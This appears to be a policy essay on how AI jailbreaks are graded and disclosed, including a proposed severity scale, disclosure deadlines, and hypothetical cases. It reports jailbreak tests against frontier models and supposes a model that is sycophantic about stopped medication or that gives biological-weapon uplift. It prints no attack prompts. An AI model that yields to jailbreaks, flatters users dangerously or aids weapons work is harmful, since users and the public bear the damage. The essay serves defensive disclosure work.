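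The government never published an assessment of how serious the finding was. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His statement is compatible with either account, that the government forced a necessary repair or that it accepted a new filter as a way out of a mistake.

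Results from other tests of Fable 5's defenses were mixed. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that before the release the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

In July the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts to break them, but that breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 per model. This supports CAISI's favorable opinion, although Pliny's claim of a universal jailbreak that same month would count against that opinion if true. FAR.AI's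 study can't settle the June dispute because it measured the overall strength of the safeguards, not the danger of Amazon's finding.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to step in. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, soon after Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

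A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader asks | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools do just as well | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
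| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows how to hack, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. Capability gain is lower if only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out.

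The grader adds up the four scores to get an initial level. But if the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the finding gets CJS-0, a rule that applies to no other axis. Without this rule, a famous jailbreak that works on every target at the first try would score well on three axes even if it produced nothing that a free scanning tool couldn't.

The final level can be higher than the initial level, for example if the model revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed flaws. It can't be lower, so a developer can't add up the scores and then argue the result down. But the developer could still choose the scores, and one that wanted a low level could judge the capability gain to be zero and stop there.

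By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably be a CJS-0, since weaker models reproduced all of it. An official who suspected that the technique could do more than the finding showed would score the capability gain higher, and the scale provides no way to decide which score is right. Using the scale would at least have narrowed a vague argument about national security to whether the technique could do more, which both sides could test.

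The score may also depend on how far the tester went. A tester who demonstrates a jailbreak on minor, known vulnerabilities to avoid creating anything dangerous gives the grader evidence for a zero, while one who uses the same jailbreak to find a new hole in widely used software gets a higher score. This scoring fits badly with Anthropic's own disclosure policy, under which testers should do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw.

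### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in the logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021, to show how a grade can change over time. Two of its three hypothetical cases are set in that month and assume that a jailbroken model can find the vulnerability but no other tool or model can. The capability gain is therefore above zero, so the grader considers the other axes and assigns the finding a more serious level.

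In the third case, a present-day model finds the same vulnerability after a jailbreak. Log4Shell is now widely known in security and scanners routinely detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is a CJS-0. The model did essentially the same thing in all three cases, but attackers' other options had improved.

A CJS grade therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it as other tools get better, because a jailbreak can become less severe without the developer fixing anything. The draft also doesn't specify whether a rival's model that anyone can easily jailbreak counts as an existing tool. If it does, the least protected model lowers the capability gain of jailbreaks on all the others. A developer could then dismiss a dangerous finding on the grounds that a competitor's poorly protected model would help too.

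### How publication changes the score

The draft gives a technique full marks for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It adds this score to those for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. Publishing a confidential jailbreak therefore increases its total by the full discoverability mark, which raises its severity by at least one level if the new total reaches the cutoff for a higher level.

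Publication makes no difference when *g* is zero, because the finding is a CJS-0 either way, or when the technique was so easy to find that it already had the maximum score. It makes a difference only for jailbreaks that give attackers something new and that few people could find for themselves, which are the ones a careful tester has most reason to withhold.

The rule has a worse effect when a developer uses it to decide how fast to act. Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity level, so a tester who keeps a finding private may get a slower response than one who posts it online. The developer could cite the low grade as a reason to delay, then blame the tester for the higher grade if the tester loses patience and publishes. One remedy would be to score each finding twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public, and to set the repair schedule by the second score.

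The draft's wording could also produce wrong scores. A technique can score zero because it takes months of specialist work "and/or" because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. An easy jailbreak could therefore score zero if a discreet tester found it, even though it also fits the description of a technique that might as well be public. Full marks would make more sense, since one person's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding it. The draft also doesn't define "trusted." A contractor under a non-disclosure agreement would surely qualify, but an anonymous tester who promises to wait might not, so the same finding could score higher because a stranger reported it.

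### Who should do the grading

Developers know the most about their own models. They can test variations of a jailbreak against filters that nobody else can see, and Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. But developers also have the most to lose from a high severity rating, especially now that one reported jailbreak has led to a worldwide shutdown. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that developers dispute outsiders' ratings.

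After the dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly when someone identifies "significant" jailbreaks, and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. If Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, grading one too low could affect both its repair and whether officials hear about it.

CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it on four axes that differ somewhat from Anthropic's:

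- Universality is the range of requests and subjects on which the jailbreak works.
- Depth is whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long conversations and tasks that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what people can already get.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

The government's response would get stronger as the grade rose, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. Depth is a useful addition, because a break-in usually takes many steps and a jailbreak that fails after one answer helps an attacker less. But government graders would not be neutral either. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, and the NSA has its own uses for undisclosed software flaws. CNAS also wants the process to "authorize public disclosure," but doesn't explain whether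 an independent tester could publish if the agencies refused.

Resilient Cyber would prefer that an existing standards group take over, arguing that a scale run by the companies under evaluation will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor that scores its own bugs. It favors OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software security risks, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. AIVSS's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so developers would have a say but not control. The article's author is also a founding member and admits to being biased.

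0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, uses its own scoring system to sort the hundreds of vulnerabilities that people submit each month. This is evidence that outside graders can grade many findings without waiting for the developer, though it doesn't show that developers agree with the scores.

Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too heavily on a single number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's proposal, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, in favor of a method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreak scores need similar context, since a customer service chatbot can do far less damage than a model that controls a company's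 live systems. This context matters a great deal when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI system, but less for the misuse that the CJS scale covers, where attackers jailbreak a model through their own account and choose what to do with the answers.

By November an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is modeled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. The Forum's six members, as Meserole lists them, include Anthropic and the three companies that Anthropic named as partners in its own draft. A common scale would let testers compare how different developers grade similar flaws. But the Forum is an association of developers, and a tester who thinks a grade is too low would also need someone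 outside the industry to hear the appeal.

### Biology

The CJS scale covers only hacking, and adapting it to biological weapons would be difficult. For software, Anthropic could check whether other models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. A grader measuring capability gain in biology the same way would have to collect potentially dangerous answers from several models and ask specialists whether the answers would work, and nobody could responsibly make the weapon to settle a disagreement.

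The CJS discoverability axis measures how easily someone can get the technique, which is a reasonable focus when the developer can block it. Biological instructions stay dangerous even after the developer blocks the technique that produced them, so a biological scale would also need a separate score for how many people have seen the output.

CNAS's axes aren't specific to hacking, so its agencies could apply them to a biological jailbreak, but they would face the same problem of measuring what the model adds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal science, health and security agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would check companies' safeguards from the inside. That would take part of the judgment away from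 developers. But the scale would rate whole models, so someone would still have to decide how serious a particular jailbreak was.

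## Disclosure rules that could contain the risks

A disclosure rule can sort findings into a few broad groups by severity and set a different delay for each, so it doesn't need an exact grade for every finding. Several recent rules and proposals take this middle position between full disclosure and permanent secrecy. They protect people who test carefully and treat publication as the normal outcome, but have testers wait longer and leave out more detail when a finding is more dangerous.

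If publication is the default, whoever wants secrecy has to justify it, and the deadline stands unless the company makes a good case for moving it. The non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in Anthropic's biology bounty instead requires testers to ask permission to speak.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and publishes the results. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, divides flaws into two classes. A flaw is a "security vulnerability" only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Most are conventional software flaws, but the class also includes a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's conduct are "behavioral flaws," such as manipulation, hate speech and sycophancy (a tendency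 to tell users what they want to hear).

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could share the weakness, and platforms that host the affected model.

For behavioral flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the wait, and whether keeping quiet would make the public safer. If an announcement would help people choose a better product and wouldn't help attackers much, there is little reason to delay.

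The policy has a hazard exception for details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Transluce can give the developer those details and leave them out of its public report. It can also withhold some test prompts from everyone, including the developer, to check later whether a repair fixed the whole problem or just blocked the examples in the report.

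Transluce does not promise advance notice to developers who have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or who have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A developer that bans testers therefore risks losing advance notice. This is a sensible incentive, but users could suffer for the developer's behavior if Transluce published a serious flaw without warning the developer. The hazard exception should prevent the worst harm by keeping dangerous techniques out of the report.

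A universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix does not meet the third condition for a security vulnerability, even though the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of one. Read strictly, the policy puts the flaws that are hardest to repair in the class with no deadline.

### A standard for evaluators

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote the standard, and the AI Evaluator Forum issued it. Its first version was last updated on December 4, 2025 (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The forum's founders include Transluce, the evaluation group METR, the research organization RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). The European AI Office has endorsed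 some of the standard's main provisions.

According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce meets this requirement with a 60-day period, but other evaluators may choose differently. The main benefit is that evaluators commit to a policy before they know whose flaws they will find, which makes it harder to give a friendly developer extra time later.

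The rest of AEF-1 concerns whether an evaluation was independent enough to trust. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes AEF-1's minimum conditions as sufficient access and resources, freedom to choose and interpret the tests, and openness about methods.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone further by asking developers to accept a deadline. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could cause large-scale harm, which the EU calls systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code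 of Practice* (2025) notes that the final text made independent external evaluation mandatory, despite earlier discussions about removing it.

Measure 3.5 requires a company that signs to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can't train its models on their tests without permission. It doesn't have to provide this access if the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already passed a risk assessment.

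The company also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing its model or publishing what they find. This combines a legal and a technical safe harbor and extends both to publication. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They don't deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and they delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
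- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The fourth condition usefully clarifies that disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat. Without that clarification, a company could describe any publication date as coercion, and evaluators would lose the leverage that Schneier thought made private reporting work.

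Under the fifth condition, the company's procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of the finding. A longer delay is allowed if it is "exceptionally necessary," for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Measure 3.5 sets no maximum for the longer delay and doesn't specify who decides whether it is necessary.

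It also doesn't name anyone to judge whether an evaluator met the conditions. In their 2024 safe harbor proposal, Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review of account bans to settle such disputes. Their most important condition for a legal safe harbor was that companies not judge good faith at their "sole discretion." Yet the bug bounty policy Anthropic posted in May 2026 still reserved "final and sole discretion" over good faith, although it generally presumed good faith in people who followed its rules.

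### Anthropic's deadlines for itself and for others

Anthropic's rules depend on what kind of flaw a tester finds. Its open program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is close to the middle position. The program requires no NDA, and testers can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of the program mentions a date after which a tester may publish if they can't agree.

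Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software bugs has a similar gap. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But it asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving that permission.

Anthropic is stricter with other people's software. It uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source programs and, with permission, in commercial ones. Until the end of 2026, it gives the vendor or maintainer 90 days before it publishes. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making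 progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit drops to seven days, with a possible seven more.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why it chose 30 days, though it notes that AI tools find vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply. That would be a good reason, because others with similar tools may find the same flaw. If outsiders had a 1% chance of finding it each day, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance that they find it during the wait from about 60% to about 26%.

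Anthropic expects volunteers who maintain free software to work to a time limit, which makes it harder to defend having no limit for jailbreaks. This comparison doesn't show that Anthropic should accept a 30-day limit, because jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently than software bugs.

### The rules side by side

The table includes CERT/CC's 45-day rule for conventional software as a reference point. The last row is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them on.

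| Rule | Who is told first | Usual embargo | What may be withheld | If the developer ignores the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Affected developers | Up to 60 days | Hazardous details, some test prompts, personal data | Transluce can publish after 60 days |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws | Decided case by case | None set | The same | Transluce can publish |
| AEF-1, requirement 5.4 | Depends on the evaluator's policy | Depends on the evaluator's policy | Depends on the evaluator's policy | Depends on the evaluator's policy |
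| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | The developer | Up to 30 business days | Not specified, but the developer can seek a longer delay for hazardous findings | The evaluator can publish after 30 business days |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic, and other affected companies if the tester chooses | No fixed limit; agreed with Anthropic | Not specified | No stated remedy |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Anthropic | No stated end | All jailbreaks, "even resolved ones" | The tester still needs permission |
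| Anthropic, flaws it reports to others from 2027 | The software's vendor or maintainer | 30 or 45 days | Full technical details, usually for 30 days after a patch | An outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline |
| CERT/CC | The vendor | 45 days | CERT/CC can decide not to publish | CERT/CC can publish after 45 days |
| Proposed clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | Limited, but no length given | Harmful outputs and full prompts | The tester can publish when the embargo ends |

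Most disclosure deadlines fall between 30 and 60 days, so having a deadline matters more than its exact length. A tester who can publish after six weeks or 60 days is in a much stronger position than one who has to wait for permission.

China's rule for conventional software has no such deadline. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that since September 2021, vendors have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days. Researchers can't publish the details until a fix is available, even if the vendor never produces one. They also can't share the details with any foreign organization except the vendor. The government learns of the flaw quickly, which most of the rules in the table don't guarantee.

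### Getting one report to everyone who needs it

Most of these rules depend on the tester knowing whom to tell. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in summer 2026, is meant to help with this. A tester first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool shows which authorities to contact and doesn't send the report.

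For other flaws, the tester fills in six to 30 fields. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the tester named. The tester can download the report without sending it, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, incident databases and coordinators. The options include CERT/CC, so the tester can bring in an experienced coordinator with the same submission.

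This would save a lot of form-filling. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, the forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI doesn't require a name, and it keeps no central copy of reports.

The only trial results for FLARE-AI so far concern ease of use. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and complained about ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option. The tool's developers fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination.

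FLARE-AI also has no embargo of its own. Nine of the 12 systems in the survey allow public disclosure, so a tester who sends one report to three developers and a public database could see it published before any of the developers has a fix. The tester has to choose recipients carefully or agree with them on a publication date.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would manage that date. It would accept reports all year and grade them by a standard that all the leading developers helped write, and outside specialists would check the dangerous outputs. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies contribute to, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long repairs take.

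Companies have already built part of this for themselves. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it regularly and publish how much they use it.

A clearinghouse would take years to set up, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list changes that companies could make immediately. One is their narrower NDA, which would cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. Another is to let an independent expert hear appeals against a low severity grade. A company could still overrule the expert, but only if its leadership signed off. Each override would count in the company's published statistics, so a company that did this routinely would have to explain why.

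### A sycophancy flaw

Suppose a nonprofit finds that a popular chatbot usually agrees with users who say they have stopped taking their prescribed medicine. Attackers could do little with this information, and the chatbot's users would benefit from knowing about it right away.

Transluce's rules treat this as a behavioral flaw, so Transluce could publish the finding immediately. It might still give the company a few days' notice to check the facts. Under the EU Code, the company could hold the finding back for six weeks, because the 30-business-day limit applies whether or not a finding is dangerous.

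The two rules could conflict. An evaluator who has access under the Code and publishes on the first day, as Transluce's policy permits, might breach the company's disclosure procedure and lose protection from retaliation. The Code also might not apply, because it provides access for studying systemic risk, and one chatbot's bad medical advice may not be a systemic risk.

Anthropic's cyber program and the proposed clearinghouse wouldn't cover the flaw because they handle jailbreaks. FLARE-AI would accept the report. Transluce's approach gives the best result here because a six-week wait would protect only the company.

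### A universal jailbreak in three models

Suppose an independent tester finds a universal jailbreak in company A's model and reports it that day. Ten days later the tester discovers that it also works on company B's model, and ten days after that, on company C's. Each company has a procedure like the one in the EU Code, with a six-week period that starts when that company learns of the finding. Ignoring public holidays, A's period ends on day 42, B's on day 52 and C's on day 62.

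If the tester published the technique on day 42, C would have had only 22 days to respond. Publishing on day 62 would be fairer to C and would break no promise to A, because the rule limits only how long a company can delay the tester. Transluce's 60 days also run from the date it notifies the affected developers, and its policy doesn't cover notifying them on different dates. The simplest solution is to check other models before the first report and tell all the companies on the same day, which FLARE-AI or a clearinghouse would make easier.

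The result also depends on which program the tester used. Someone who found the jailbreak through Anthropic's open cyber program could warn B and C right away. Someone who found it in a biology bounty might need the first company's permission, although the technique could be equally dangerous in all three models. A tester can also report a universal jailbreak involving biological threats through Anthropic's public form, but those reports don't go to the other two companies.

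If A and B fix the problem within three weeks and C never answers, Transluce would normally publish after 60 days, because its policy does not treat C's silence as a reason for an extension. The hazard exception would let it withhold the prompt while reporting that the jailbreak existed, that A and B had fixed it and that C had not.

Naming company C would tell attackers which model to try, but omitting its name would protect the only company that ignored the warning and leave its customers unaware that they should avoid the model. A reasonable compromise is to ask CERT/CC to contact C first, and to name C if that fails. Anthropic similarly turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response. If C is named, attackers would still have to find the technique, which is hard if the jailbreak is universal and the model is well defended.

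### Biological uplift in an open-weight model

The third finding is the hardest. A biologist discovers that a model anyone can download gives expert help with one difficult step in producing a dangerous virus, and the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

None of the deadlines fits this case. This flaw doesn't meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, which requires a feasible fix. Transluce's hazard exception does apply and specifically mentions open-weight models, but it has no end date. The EU Code would probably permit a delay beyond 30 business days because publication could materially increase the risk, but it doesn't set an end date either.

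The rules also differ on who should be told. Transluce's policy mentions the developer and platforms that host the model, which could at least stop offering the download. It doesn't mention governments or the companies that make DNA to order, although they may be best able to prevent an attack. The clearinghouse would do better here because it would notify government bodies at the same time as developers. FLARE-AI could deliver the report to many organizations at once, but the biologist should not include the model's answers, because most recipients wouldn't need them.

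A better rule for this case would set the embargo by how long defenders need to do their work, rather than how long the developer needs. The biologist would tell the hosting platforms, a government biosecurity office and the DNA companies. The public would learn that the model had a dangerous capability once the DNA companies had updated their screening, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if they had not. Nobody would publish the prompts and answers, but approved researchers could apply to see them, as they can for some restricted biology papers.

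### Leaks

A report about an unfixed universal jailbreak is valuable to attackers, and each organization that receives it gives them another place to steal it from. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 3% for three recipients and 18% for 20.

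FLARE-AI has no central store of reports for attackers to steal, but it makes it easy to send a report to 20 places. A clearinghouse could limit each report to the few organizations that need it, but it would hold everyone's reports in one place, perhaps with copies of testers' identity documents. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralizing flaw information could attract attackers looking for unpatched problems.

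Incident databases and clearinghouses could both reduce the risk by separating the summary of a flaw from the technique that triggers it. An incident database can record that a model failed without including the prompt, which only the affected developers need. A clearinghouse could also delete its copy of the prompt once the affected companies confirm their fixes, but it could no longer check whether the jailbreak had started working again.

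### Developers who stall

A disclosure deadline works only if somebody enforces it. Anthropic has had trouble meeting its own 90-day deadline for vulnerabilities it reports to others. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck found that ten vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list had passed the deadline but had not been disclosed. Another 168 were due to reach it within a month. VulnCheck also thought Anthropic's policy contradicted itself about when to publish.

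Anthropic (2026) says that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may not tell Anthropic about every repair. The new 30-day limit won't apply to this backlog, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027. But if maintainers repair those just as slowly, Anthropic will have to choose between publishing flaws that attackers can still use and missing its own deadline.

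Anthropic tries to avoid overwhelming maintainers by agreeing on a manageable pace with them before it sends many reports. A short deadline is fairer to AI developers than to volunteer maintainers, because AI developers have large staffs and can update a hosted model for everyone at once.

A developer can also delay publication by staying in touch with the evaluator. Transluce's 60-day period can be extended by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort, and the policy doesn't limit the number of extensions. Anthropic's 14-day extension is harder to abuse. Deadlines would be more credible if evaluators announced each extension without describing the flaw, so that outsiders could see which developers kept asking for more time.

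### Hazard as an excuse

Every rule that allows secrecy for dangerous findings gives companies a reason to call embarrassing findings dangerous. The EU Code is vulnerable to this because its exception depends on whether publication would "materially increase the systemic risk." The developer knows the most about that risk and gains the most from a delay.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, decides what is too hazardous to publish by using a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavorable. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

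Readers of a SecureBio report can therefore tell a harmless deletion from an important one, which they can't do when a developer simply asks for more time. The same practice would work under the Code. A company that wanted more than 30 business days could give its reasons to an outside expert, who would set a new date, and the evaluator could disclose that a delay was in force.

Reasons for secrecy can also expire. Anthropic's Project Glasswing originally required partners to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reports that the partners had asked for this, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed the rule to let them share findings more widely, including with the public, if they followed responsible disclosure standards. Lawmakers and others had argued that the restriction put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. A review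 date in the original rule would have forced Anthropic and its partners to reconsider it without outside pressure.

### Testers outside any agreement

Most of these rules protect or bind only people with some tie to an institution. Transluce's policy applies to Transluce, and AEF-1 applies to organizations that adopt it. The EU Code forbids retaliation against evaluators the company selected by its own criteria. A student who finds a flaw using an ordinary account may have no protection under any of them.

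The clearinghouse could also exclude some of these people, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. Verification makes sense before the clearinghouse pays a bounty or gives someone access to dangerous material, but it makes less sense for a person who only wants to report a jailbreak, since they already have the technique. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and verify identity only when the tester wants something in return.

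Evaluators with an agreement can also have less freedom than the rules suggest. Transluce acknowledges that an NDA for privileged access may prevent it from following its own policy, and promises only to respect the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator that depends on a developer for free access or computing credits may hesitate to publish something that could lose it the next contract.

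Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. Evaluators who designed a project but did not control the computing, funding or model access it needed were at most partly independent. A developer can decline to renew its arrangement with such an evaluator instead of banning or suing it. The EU Code's ban on "technical retaliation" might cover that, but the evaluator would have to show that the developer ended its access because of what the evaluator published.
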